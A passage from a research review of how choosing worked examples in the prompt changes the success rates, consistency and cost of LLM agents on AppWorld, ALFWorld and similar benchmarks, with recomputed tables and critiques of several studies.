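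| Two by cosine similarity | 63.7% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 12.6 |
| Two by BERTScore-recall | 64.9% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
| Two as a set (Set-BSR) | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

The total gain can be split by moving from no example to the best setup one change at a time:

| Change | Tasks solved | Solved in repeated runs | All three variants solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the fixed example | +15.5 | +18.5 | +15.2 |
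| Use a random agent-made example instead | +8.3 | +3.0 | +7.1 |
| Use the most similar example instead | +5.1 | +13.6 | +7.1 |
| Use two examples chosen as a set | +1.8 | +4.2 | +9.0 |
| Total | +30.7 | +39.3 | +38.4 |

A fixed example, chosen without comparing it with the task, accounts for 23.8 of the 30.7 points gained in success rate. That makes sense because AppWorld tasks have a lot in common. A trajectory about Spotify playlists can show an agent how to log in to an app, read the documentation and mark a task as complete, even if the new task is about payments. The fixed example also reduced the number of steps from 21.9 to 14.6, which suggests that the agent spent less time working out how to use the apps.

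The 8.3-point gain from switching to random agent-made examples is harder to interpret. The fixed condition uses a single handwritten trajectory, which Gupta and colleagues describe as simplified, while the random condition averages over many. The handwritten example may have scored lower because people wrote it or because it happened to be a poor example.

The split also depends on the order of the changes. If the third step uses BERTScore-recall instead of cosine similarity, one relevant example adds only 2.1 points. A second example chosen by ranking then adds 3.9, and choosing the two as a set adds 0.9. Either way, matching examples to the task adds 6.9 points in total, but it is unclear how much of that comes from the second example. Adding a second example made no difference when examples were random, and it lowered the score from 64.0% to 63.7% when they were chosen by cosine similarity.

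Gupta and colleagues say in their introduction that one similar trajectory beats the fixed one by 16 points, but the difference in their results table is 13.4 points (64.0% against 50.6%).

### Was choosing a set better than ranking?

Set selection scored 65.8% and ranking by the same measure scored 64.9%, a difference of one and a half tasks out of 168. (Half a task is possible because the scores appear to be averages over runs.) Gupta and colleagues report no error bars, but later work on the same tasks gives a rough idea of the noise. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) ran four models on Test-N three times each without additional training. The standard deviation between runs of the same model was 1.2 to 1.9 points, which is larger than the 0.9-point difference between the two selection methods.

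Set selection also leads on the other measures, by 103 tasks to 100 in repeated runs and by 30 scenarios to 28 on all three variants. These differences are also small and come from the same runs, so they aren't separate confirmations. Set selection may well be slightly better than ranking here, but the experiment is too small to show it.

### More repeatable success

Relevance improved consistency across repeated runs more than it improved the average success rate. Replacing a random example with the most similar one raised the success rate by 5.1 points and the share of tasks solved repeatedly by 13.6 points. Relevance accounts for about 45% of the total gain in tasks solved repeatedly and 22% of the total gain in success rate.

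The published figures allow a further calculation. Every success rate in the table corresponds to a whole or half number of tasks, which is what two runs per task would produce. If there were two runs, with an average success rate of m and a share r of tasks solved both times, then the share solved at least once is

2m − r

because adding the two runs' success rates counts the tasks solved both times twice. The results are:

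| Examples in the prompt | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 tasks | 37 tasks |
| One fixed, handwritten | 102 | 68 |
| One random | 125 | 73 |
| One by cosine similarity | 119 | 96 |
| Two as a set | 118 | 103 |

With one random example, the agent solved slightly more tasks at least once than it did with the best selection method, but the number it solved both times was 30 lower. So matching examples to tasks made the agent more consistent, but it doesn't seem to have widened the range of tasks that GPT-4o could solve.

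Some of the inconsistency may come from the examples. If the program drew a new random trajectory for the second run, the agent had two different prompts and so two chances to see something useful. With similarity-based selection, both runs had the same examples. Either way, selection matters a lot to someone who wants to rely on the agent to pay bills, but someone who only wants to know whether the model can ever complete a task, given a couple of tries, would have learned about as much from random examples.

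### What whole trajectories cost

Whole trajectories are expensive because the model processes them again at every step. Gupta and colleagues estimate that each additional trajectory adds around 100,000 tokens per task, which implies roughly 8,000 tokens per trajectory at about 12 steps per task. Going from one trajectory to two raised the average cost per task by 40%, even though the agent needed fewer steps.

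*Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for a different AppWorld agent, based on OpenAI's smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The agent processed about 118,000 input tokens per task over 19 steps without examples, and about 217,000 over 12 steps with retrieved examples. The examples nearly tripled the input per step, but the agent took fewer steps, so the total rose by a little over 80%.

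The extra tokens can add much less to the bill than their number suggests. Companies that serve models can store their computation for an unchanging part of the prompt and charge less when that text is reused. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, measured this for long written guidance with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. About 92% of the input tokens came from storage, which cut the input bill by 83%. Whole trajectories should benefit similarly, since they stay near the start of the prompt and don't change during a task.

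### Smaller examples

One of the two ways Gupta and colleagues tried to shorten examples was to use step-level snippets. Each snippet adds very few tokens because it stays in the prompt for only one step. Adding snippets to other setups generally raised the score, though by less than whole trajectories did.

In Gupta and colleagues' final comparison, adding snippets to two trajectories chosen as a set didn't improve the agent's scores, although they conclude that the best approach is to use as many trajectories as possible and then add a few snippets. On Test-N, the agent solved 65.8% of tasks, and all three variants in 53.6% of scenarios, both with and without snippets. (The identical results may be a coincidence or a copying error.) On Test-C, the success rate was 38.2% with snippets and 38.7% without. Perhaps two well-chosen trajectories already contained most of the steps that the snippets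 would have supplied.

Snippets look more useful as a replacement for trajectories. Sarukkai and colleagues compared whole trajectories, retrieved once per task, with snippets of three to five steps, retrieved again at each step. GPT-4.1-mini solved 54% of Test-N tasks with the trajectories and 55% with the snippets, and the trajectories cost 60% more. Sarukkai and colleagues used longer snippets than Gupta and colleagues did. They also chose snippets by the similarity of the task, the plan and the current thought, while Gupta and colleagues used only the thought. Either difference might explain why the snippets did about as well as whole trajectories.

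The other way to shorten examples was to divide the tasks into subtasks. In a plan-and-execute agent, the model lists the subtasks in response to one prompt, and a ReAct agent then carries them out one at a time. For the Venmo request, the plan is to log in, find Stacy among the user's contacts, create the payment request, and mark the task as complete. The program can retrieve examples for each subtask separately. Gupta and colleagues collected 833 solved subtasks from 134 tasks, an average of 6.2 per task.

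These examples were much shorter than full trajectories, so more of them fit in the prompt. But the plan-and-execute agent did worse than the ReAct agent however many examples it received. Gupta and colleagues think this is because the model has to plan before it has seen any of the data. For example, one plan in their prompts includes a step to fetch a list of coworkers from the phone app using the access token for Venmo, which is a different app. A ReAct agent can change its approach when it discovers such a problem, but a plan-and-execute agent has to work around its fixed list of subtasks.

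### Apps that no example covers

On Test-C, the success rate rose from 33.6% with the fixed example to 38.7% with two trajectories chosen as a set, a gain of about 21 tasks out of 417. The share of scenarios in which the agent solved all three variants rose from 18.0% to 24.8%. On Test-N, the same change of examples raised the success rate by 15.2 points, about three times the gain on Test-C.

No trajectory in the pool shows the unseen apps, so the gain must come from habits that carry over between apps, from tasks that also involve familiar apps, or from both. A more sophisticated selection method would not have found a demonstration of an app that GPT-4o had never used.

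Gaps in the examples can matter even when the apps are familiar. Sarukkai and colleagues looked at 53 Test-N tasks that GPT-4.1-mini failed with three retrieved examples but a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved without any. One task was to remove songs from a Spotify queue. Claude deleted them from back to front, which kept the positions of the remaining targets unchanged. One of the retrieved examples showed how to read the queue, but none showed an effective way to delete songs from it.

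Sarukkai and colleagues asked another language model to find the cause of each of the 53 failures. It linked 48 of them to the examples, and in 33 of those the examples lacked an operation that the task needed. This supports the idea behind set selection. But a model that looks for something missing will usually find it, and they didn't run the same analysis on successful attempts, some of which may also have lacked a relevant example.

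### A smaller model with the same examples

Gupta and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's trajectories to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Compared with the fixed example, snippets and two trajectories chosen as a set raised its success rate on Test-N by 14.3 points and reduced the number of steps by 40%. GPT-4o itself gained a similar 15.2 points from set selection, so the smaller model could make about as much use of the examples.

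In experiments by Sarukkai and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini scored 28% zero-shot and 55% with examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 51% zero-shot. If an evaluator had tested GPT-4.1-mini with examples and GPT-4.1 without them, the smaller model would have looked slightly more capable.

### Prompted agents and trained agents

The choice of examples also changed how GPT-4o ranked against trained agents. Chen and colleagues had trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld in eleven ways, and Gupta and colleagues compared their GPT-4o results with those scores. GPT-4o ranked tenth out of twelve on Test-N with the fixed example and second with two trajectories chosen as a set.

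The only agent ahead of it on Test-N is the best version of LOOP, with 71.3%. LOOP is a form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), LOOP runs the model several times on the same task and compares each run's reward with the average of the others. It then reinforces the runs that did better and limits how much each update can change the model.

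Gupta and colleagues write that GPT-4o with selected examples can outperform all but the best trained agents. This is true on Test-N, but on Test-C GPT-4o scored 38.7% and three trained agents did better. Two versions of LOOP scored 45.7% and 40.8%, and an agent trained with a related method called GRPO scored 39.5%. Training may have taught the model something more general than two trajectories can convey, but the comparison can't establish this because the agents use different models. Separating the effect of training from that of starting with GPT-4o would require testing a Qwen2.5-32B agent with selected examples.

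### Where AppWorld scores stand now

Because of the cost, Gupta and colleagues tested agents only on AppWorld. They used two models, both from 2024, and newer models start from much higher scores. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models as ordinary ReAct agents with their reasoning modes turned off. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with AppWorld's official ReAct agent, and Kopiczko and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with one fixed demonstration.

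| Agent | Test-N | Test-C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one fixed example | 50.6% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, two examples chosen as a set | 65.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one fixed example | 89.3% | not reported |

The setups differ in their prompts and step limits, so small gaps between rows mean little. (Wang and colleagues also list the GPT-4o method at 68.5% and 38.9%, slightly above the figures Gupta and colleagues published.) Still, GPT-4o with selected examples scored higher on Test-N than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released more than a year later. On Test-C, where the examples helped less, GPT-5.1 was almost 14 points ahead.

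Better example selection could add at most 10.7 points to GPT-5.6 Luna's score on Test-N, about a third of the gain that GPT-4o got from examples. GPT-5.6 Luna solved all three variants in 82.1% of scenarios, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o at its best, so relevant examples have less inconsistency to remove.

Adding examples without selecting them did little for DeepSeek-V3.1 on Test-N. Zhang and colleagues filled its prompt with as many training examples as would fit, using the same ones for every task. The success rate rose from 63.7% to 64.3%, a difference of one task. On Test-C it rose from 41.5% to 46.0%, or about 19 tasks. For GPT-4o, by contrast, examples helped more on Test-N. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether a large, varied collection is more useful for unfamiliar tasks than a few close matches.

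The high scores partly reflect how familiar this kind of task has become. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes AppWorld as a testbed for reinforcement learning, now the dominant way to turn small models into specialist agents. When *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated harder tasks for the same apps, the scores of four agents fell by between 29% and 41% of their original values. Selected examples would have more room to raise scores on those tasks than on Test-N.

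## Does it matter where the examples come from?

Gupta and colleagues drew all their agent-made AppWorld examples from a single pool, which GPT-4o had filled by solving training tasks. Their results can't show how the scores would have changed if GPT-4o had solved the same tasks again in different ways. Sarukkai and colleagues, in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples*, built several pools from the same tasks by the same procedure, and the agent's success rate varied with the pool it used.

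### How an agent fills its own pool

Their agent begins with a few handwritten trajectories (18 for ALFWorld) and a set of training tasks with a checker. It looks up examples many times during each task:

1. The program retrieves the trajectories with the most similar goals, and the agent writes a plan for the whole task.
2. The program searches again, using the goal, the plan and the first observation, and the agent writes a thought.
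3. The program searches again with the goal, the plan and that thought, and the agent chooses an action. These examples stay in the prompt for the next thought.
4. Step 3 repeats until the task ends. As on AppWorld, only successful trajectories enter the pool.

Each search averages cosine similarity over all the texts it compares. During the task, the agent sees only the relevant segments of old trajectories. The test tasks are separate from the training tasks, so the agent never sees an earlier attempt at the task it is being tested on.

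The program discards failures because they are hard to learn from. A failed attempt usually contains many sensible steps and a few bad ones, and the final result doesn't show which are which. An agent that imitated the whole attempt would repeat the mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how such mistakes can accumulate. Agents tend to follow the records they retrieve, so an error in one record can reappear in new attempts, which are then added to the memory. Across three agents, selectively adding and deleting records improved performance by an average of 10 points over simpler policies.

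Sarukkai and colleagues ran their method with GPT-4o-mini and five random seeds. Adding the agent's own successes to the pool of handwritten examples raised the success rate from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld. The rate rose from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, in which the agent answers questions by querying a database, and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, in which it combines elements to make a target object.

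This doesn't show that agent-made examples are better than handwritten ones. The agent could attempt up to 3,500 ALFWorld training tasks, so its pool grew far beyond the original 18 trajectories, and a search is more likely to find a close match in a larger pool. Separating the effect of pool size from the effect of who made the examples would require comparing handwritten and agent-made pools of the same size.

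### Why some successful examples cause failures

A checker can mark a trajectory as a success even when the agent made a bad decision. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found this in a web agent that stores written advice from its past attempts. On travel tasks, the map website sometimes failed to load, and the agent estimated the distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass. The agent then saved this method as advice and used it on later tasks instead of the website's route planner. The earlier this advice entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it.

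To find such examples, Sarukkai and colleagues record what happens when the agent uses each one. They score a trajectory τ by

Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢ · fᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ fᵢ(τ)

where the sums run over the tasks for which the program retrieved τ, oᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the program retrieved τ during that task. Suppose the program retrieved a trajectory twice in one successful task, four times in another, and six times in a failed one. Its score is (2 + 4) / 12 = 0.5, even though the agent completed two of the three tasks. Failed attempts often run until the step limit, which gives the program more chances to retrieve the same trajectory, so they will tend to count for more.

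A low Q score doesn't prove that an example is harmful, because the program may have retrieved it mainly for hard tasks. The selection rule partly corrects for this by comparing trajectories of the same training task, which share a goal and so tend to come up for similar new tasks. Several agents fill separate databases in parallel, and for each training task the program keeps only the successful trajectory with the highest Q score across all the databases. An example that the program has retrieved fewer than three times gets a neutral score. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) also keeps one success per training task, but chooses it by a separate measure of the trajectory's quality.

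Their other curation method selects among whole databases. The parallel agents begin with the same handwritten examples. After 10 training tasks, and each time that number doubles, the program compares the agents' success rates since the last check and replaces the worst database with a copy of the best. This can preserve combinations of examples that work well together, which scoring trajectories one by one would miss. But the early comparisons are very noisy, because a success rate of 80% over ten tasks has a standard error of about 13 points. The choice is therefore close to random in the early rounds, when each new example can influence the largest number of later ones.

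With both methods, the success rate reached 93% on ALFWorld, 82% on InterCode-SQL and 68% on Wordcraft, according to the conference poster by Sarukkai and colleagues. Each rate is about four percentage points higher than the agent achieved by simply storing every success. Filling several databases multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of databases, but adds none at test time.

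### A larger model or more attempts

The gain on ALFWorld is about as large as the gain from using a bigger model or giving the agent more tries:

| Setup | Success rate on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, handwritten pool | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two tries per task | 87% |
| GPT-4o, handwritten pool | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini, own successes added | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini, three tries per task | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini, own successes with both curation methods | 93% |

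The rows with several tries use the handwritten pool and count a task as solved if any try succeeds. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with its own successes as examples differ by about one task out of 134, so it is safer to treat their scores as equal. GPT-4o had only the handwritten pool and might have scored higher with a pool of its own successes, so the comparison shows how much a pool can raise a score, but not that GPT-4o-mini is as capable as GPT-4o.

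The results for several tries also suggest that the larger pool may mostly have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, as relevant examples seem to have done for GPT-4o on AppWorld. If GPT-4o-mini had the same 73% chance on every task, two independent tries would solve 1 − 0.27² = 93% of tasks, and three would solve 98%. The actual figures were 87% and 92%, so the failures were concentrated on some of the tasks. Still, the agent solved 92% of tasks at least once in three tries using only handwritten examples, so the 89% it reached in a single try with its own pool doesn't require any new ability.

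In their later *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai and colleagues compared newer models on ALFWorld, using 500 examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Model | No examples | Claude's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 94% |

Without examples, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scores almost three times as high as GPT-4.1-mini, but with examples their scores are level. Claude also improved when given its own successes as examples, completing about seven more tasks. These results don't establish that a weaker model should learn from a stronger one, because GPT-4.1-mini might have done as well with hundreds of its own successes, if it could have collected that many with a starting success rate of 18%.

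### The same procedure can produce different pools

Sarukkai and colleagues found that the five runs of their basic method on InterCode-SQL differed noticeably. A language model's outputs are partly random, so two agents with the same starting pool will solve different tasks, or solve some of the same tasks differently. Those solutions become new examples that influence each agent's next attempts, making the pools increasingly different.

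This adds a source of error that repeated testing can't remove. Suppose an evaluator fills K pools independently and tests each of them R times on a fixed set of tasks. The variance of the average score is

σ²(pool) / K + σ²(run) / (K · R)

where σ²(pool) is the variance of the true success rate between pools and σ²(run) is the variance between repeated tests of the same pool. Increasing R shrinks only the second term. An evaluator who fills one pool and tests it ten times can report a precise score, but it is the score for that pool, and another pool from the same procedure might give a score several points away.

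The differences between five runs could also be partly due to chance in the tests themselves. A further experiment by Sarukkai and colleagues is more convincing. They built one database from the trajectory with the highest Q for each training task, and another from the trajectory with the lowest. Both databases covered the same training tasks and contained only successes, but the agent did better with the high-scoring examples. If the agent had solved a training task only once, the same trajectory went into both databases, which reduced the contrast between them. The experiment shows that the quality of successful examples matters, but it doesn't show how much two ordinary pools are likely to differ, because neither database came from an ordinary run.

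Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, measured a similar contrast in a simulated robot. Its model receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements. For each task, they drew 60 random pools of five demonstrations from a set of 20, ran the robot ten times with each pool, and estimated how much each demonstration contributed to success. They then tested the robot from new starting positions, with 760 attempts per method over 19 tasks:

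| Five demonstrations in the pool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated usefulness | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the starting scene | 55.7% |
| Random | 55.5% |
| Lowest estimated usefulness | 43.8% |

The best and worst pools differed by 22.6 points, while choosing by visual similarity was no better than choosing at random. A robot's camera images differ greatly from the text that a language-model agent reads, so the similarity result may not hold for such agents. Noise is probably a problem for them too. Depending on the task, chance accounted for 73% to 100% of the variance in success rates among the 60 random pools. Li and colleagues could detect the useful demonstrations only by averaging over many pools, and their estimates for individual demonstrations remained unreliable. A ten-point gap between two pools after ten attempts each is almost no evidence of which is better.

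### How large a pool needs to be

Most of the improvement that Sarukkai and colleagues saw with self-made pools came in the first quarter of the training tasks. *Inference-Time Distillation* reports the same pattern on ALFWorld, where GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 18% without examples to 83.6% with a pool of 100, but only to about 87% when another 400 were added. Retrieving more examples at each step also had diminishing returns. The success rate was 75% with one example, 86% with four, and between 86% and 88% with six to ten.

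ALFWorld has only six types of task, so a hundred examples can cover each type many times. A pool of the agent's own successes is also limited because it gains the most examples from tasks the agent already does well and none from tasks it never solves.

Curation also matters less when pools are larger. In the robot experiments, useful demonstrations outperformed similar ones by 12.9 points with pools of three and 11.8 with pools of five, on seven of the tasks, but by only 0.7 with pools of ten. When a pool contains half of the available demonstrations, even a poor selection rule will include some of the good ones.

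### Newer models

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested stored trajectories with three recent open-weight models. Each agent went through ten rounds of training tasks and then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows results, averaged over three seeds, for an ordinary ReAct agent and one that retrieves its own past trajectories. ScienceWorld is a text simulator of school science experiments.

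| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% → 41.6% | 33.3% → 45.3% | 9.4% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% → 84.4% | 36.0% → 50.7% | 27.2% → 43.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.7% → 96.0% | 43.3% → 48.0% | 44.2% → 51.7% |

Stored trajectories helped in all nine cases, by an average of 13 points. This memory keeps failed attempts too, so discarding failures isn't essential, though the experiment doesn't show whether discarding them would have helped more. Storing the model's own rules and summaries of its attempts worked less well in seven of the nine cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken rule influences later attempts, and that the model then derives the same mistake from the records of those attempts.

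The seeds gave similar results, with a standard deviation that averaged 1.7 points with stored trajectories and 1.8 points without, so filling a memory didn't make the final score less stable here. Ye and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5-mini on web tasks. They compared an agent without memory to two methods that store written workflows or advice, running each method three times. Scores varied more between runs with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory, 7.8 points with a method called ReasoningBank, and 2.8 points with the other method. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and both methods share the same baseline runs, so the count of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks. The studies also differed in what they measured. Ye and colleagues counted every task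 the agent attempted while its memory was still growing, whereas Wang and colleagues tested only the finished memory.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the order of the tasks changed the results by more than chance variation would. In the benchmark's default order, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 points, which is within the noise. In shuffled orders it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. The default order tends to put easy tasks before hard ones, so the agent could build its memory from tasks it mostly solved. Giving the model more information when it wrote the advice, such as the checker's criteria and any error messages, recovered 31% of the loss.

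Which method looks best also depends on what the evaluator tests. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for an agent to store lessons from simulated trading, and no method did well on all the tests. One form of memory gave the worst results on new tasks similar to those the agent had learned from. But when the market's behaviour changed, agents with that memory improved the most after seeing two examples of the new behaviour.

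## When do examples lower the score, and do stronger models still need them?

Examples raised the success rate in most of the experiments described so far, usually because the pool contained solved tasks much like the new one. When the examples show a different type of task, the score can fall almost to zero. Examples can also lower the score of a model that would do better using its own approach, so gains measured on models from 2023 and 2024 may not apply to later models.

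### Examples of the wrong type

Yao and colleagues always showed their ALFWorld agent two examples of the same type as the new task, such as two cleaning tasks before a cleaning task. In the 2024 paper *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati replaced one or both examples with ones from another type of task and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They also tested a version with six examples, one of each type. They ran two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on all 134 test tasks. To save money, they ran GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on only 60, ten of each type.

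| Model | Tasks | Both examples match | One matches | Neither matches | Six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% | prompt too long |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 6.6% | 50.0% |

With two mismatched examples, Claude 3 Opus completed 4 tasks instead of 34, and GPT-4 completed none instead of 14. The two GPT-3.5 models fell from 37 tasks to 2 and from 60 to 7. These drops are too large to be due to chance.

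One matching example was usually enough to prevent the collapse. The exception was GPT-3.5-Instruct, which fell from 60 tasks to 24 even with one match. The matching example came second in these prompts, directly before the new task. In the six-example prompts it came last, because that position had worked best for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The smaller differences for GPT-4 and Claude could easily be due to chance. Two scores near 50% on separate samples of 60 tasks have to differ by about 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and two scores near 20% by about 14. Each agent faced the same 60 tasks every time, which makes somewhat smaller differences detectable. But with one matching example instead of two, Claude scored only two tasks higher (about 3 points) and GPT-4 only four tasks lower (about 7 points).

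*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) is the journal version of the same study and adds 95% confidence intervals, but these are too narrow. For a score of 50% they run from 40.2% to 59.8%, which would be right for 100 tasks, but the study used 60, which gives a range of about 37% to 63%. The journal version also puts GPT-3.5-Instruct at 50.7% with matching examples, eight tasks more than before, and leaves its other ALFWorld scores unchanged. A second version of GPT-4 dropped sharply in the same way as the first, from 26.7% to 3.3%.

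Another test kept the type of task the same but replaced 36 names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet" and "oven" for "microwave". The simulator kept the original names. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, but GPT-3.5-Instruct's rose from 44.7% to 47.6%. GPT-4 completed six fewer tasks and Claude four fewer.

The replacement also changed parts of other words, so this wasn't a clean test of synonyms. In the example that Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati print, the substitute for "pen" turned the command "open refrigerator 1" into "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and "potato" became "saucepanato". An agent that copied such a command would make no progress.

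### Why the scores collapsed

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati conclude that the agents succeeded by imitating similar examples, and that ReAct prompting brings out little reasoning. They argue that an agent that reasons should cope with a different type of household task, because the six types share up to 80% of their actions.

The other actions matter a great deal, though. The prompt for the GPT models contained no list of commands. It told them to interact with a household to solve a task, and then went straight to the examples. Going by what each type of task requires, the mismatched examples left out an essential command in five of the six cases:

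| New task | Examples shown | Command the examples lack |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examine an object under a lamp | put |
| Clean an object | Cool an object | clean |
| Heat an object | Put an object somewhere | heat |
| Cool an object | Put two objects somewhere | cool |
| Examine an object under a lamp | Clean an object | switch on the lamp |
| Put two objects somewhere | Heat an object | none |

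An agent that has never seen the heating command has to guess its wording, and ALFWorld returns only "Nothing happens" when the guess is wrong. The collapse may therefore be largely due to missing information about the simulator. This would also explain why a single matching example, which supplies the command, restored most of the score for three of the four models.

Two smaller experiments avoid this problem because the examples contain every command the agent needs. On tasks that involve putting two objects somewhere, GPT-3.5-Instruct succeeded 52% of the time with matching examples, but only 9% when the examples showed the same procedure with one object. On tasks with a single object, heating examples lowered its success rate from 18% to 0%, although a heating task also ends with putting the object down. The test set averages about 22 tasks per type, so the first drop is nine or ten tasks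 and the second is only about four. Together with this model's large drop when only one example matched, these results are better evidence of shallow imitation than the headline figures.

Mismatched examples may also have misled agents that could have done the task without any. This would follow from the causal argument behind *DICE*, that details of the old task leak into the new one, and from the finding that motivated GRASE-DC, that examples with similar descriptions but different plans can be worse than random ones.

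A zero-shot control would help to separate these explanations, but neither version of the study includes one. The evaluator would put a full list of commands in every prompt, then compare the agent's performance with no examples, mismatched examples and matching examples. If the agent does well with matching examples and with none, but badly with mismatched ones, the mismatched examples are misleading it. If it does well only with matching examples, it depends on having something similar to imitate. If it does well in all three conditions, missing commands caused most of the original collapse.

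Later zero-shot results make it unlikely that success on ALFWorld always depends on imitating examples. In experiments by Sarukkai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 89% of the tasks without any examples. But it is a newer model in a different program, so this result doesn't establish whether GPT-3.5 was relying on imitation in 2024.

### When a good example has the wrong form

Examples can lower the score even when they show the right type of task. Bhambri and colleagues deleted the thoughts from the matching examples, a change that had lowered PaLM-540B's score in Yao and colleagues' experiments. The score of the newer of the two GPT-4 versions rose from 26.7% (16 tasks) with thoughts to 70.0% (42 tasks) without them, while Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 56.6% to 43.3%.

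Thoughts could cause problems even when they weren't wrong. GPT-3.5-Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an invalid command, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so about 80% of the time. Moving all the thoughts in an example to the beginning, so that the agent planned once and then only acted, raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 46.6%. The rate still fell to 10.4% when neither example matched the new task.

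Bhambri and colleagues also added two failed commands, with the simulator's reply, to each example, and report that most models did better with these than with the ordinary ReAct examples. But their printed version of this prompt contains no thoughts either, so it is fairer to compare it with the examples that had only the thoughts removed. Compared with those, the examples with failed commands raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 34.3% to 43.3% and Claude's from 43.3% to 53.3%, but lowered GPT-4's from 70% to 60%. The changes for GPT-4 and Claude are six tasks each, so they could be due to chance.

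Some of the scores depended more on output format than on what the examples showed about housework. All the Claude models scored 0% with the original prompt. The researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else, which helped Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet but not the smaller Haiku. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%. GPT-4o scored 0% with every set of examples because it put explanations before its commands, and the program could not interpret the result. But in the program used by Sarukkai and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 88% of ALFWorld tasks.

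In such a setup, it's hard to infer much about reasoning from a low score. A model may understand the example and the new task but still fail because it produces text that the simulator rejects.

### Reasoning models with worked solutions

A model trained to reason at length before answering may gain less from worked examples. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five such models, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and two trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The problems came from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

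For each problem, the program retrieved the most similar questions from a collection of 114,000 and placed their full solutions, including the reasoning, in the prompt. Accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks. On AIME, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 points with three. On GPQA, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 points with three.

Poor examples are probably not the cause, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions and two of the models had been trained on its reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may mistake a similar problem for the same one and copy steps that don't apply, or that it may fail to extract the general method from the example.

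One of Wang and colleagues' illustrations of copying is weaker than it looks. The problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The worked example used the same digits for another purpose and split them into two groups with sums of about 18. The model then concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues treat this conclusion as a mistake, but it is correct.

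The conclusion is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, and a number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. They can't differ by an odd number, because 36 is even, and a difference of 22 would require four different digits that add up to 7. The model may still have copied the step without deriving it, and it overlooked the requirement that the last digit be even.

Their illustration of the second explanation is more convincing. In a problem about a row of 16 chairs, nobody may have a neighbour on both sides, so three adjacent chairs can't all be occupied. The worked example in the prompt listed forbidden pairs of neighbours. The model banned all pairs of neighbours instead of adapting the method to groups of three, so it solved a different problem.

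Wang and colleagues also tested at what point the examples do their damage. They write the probability of a reasoning trace z and an answer y, given a question x and demonstrations D, as

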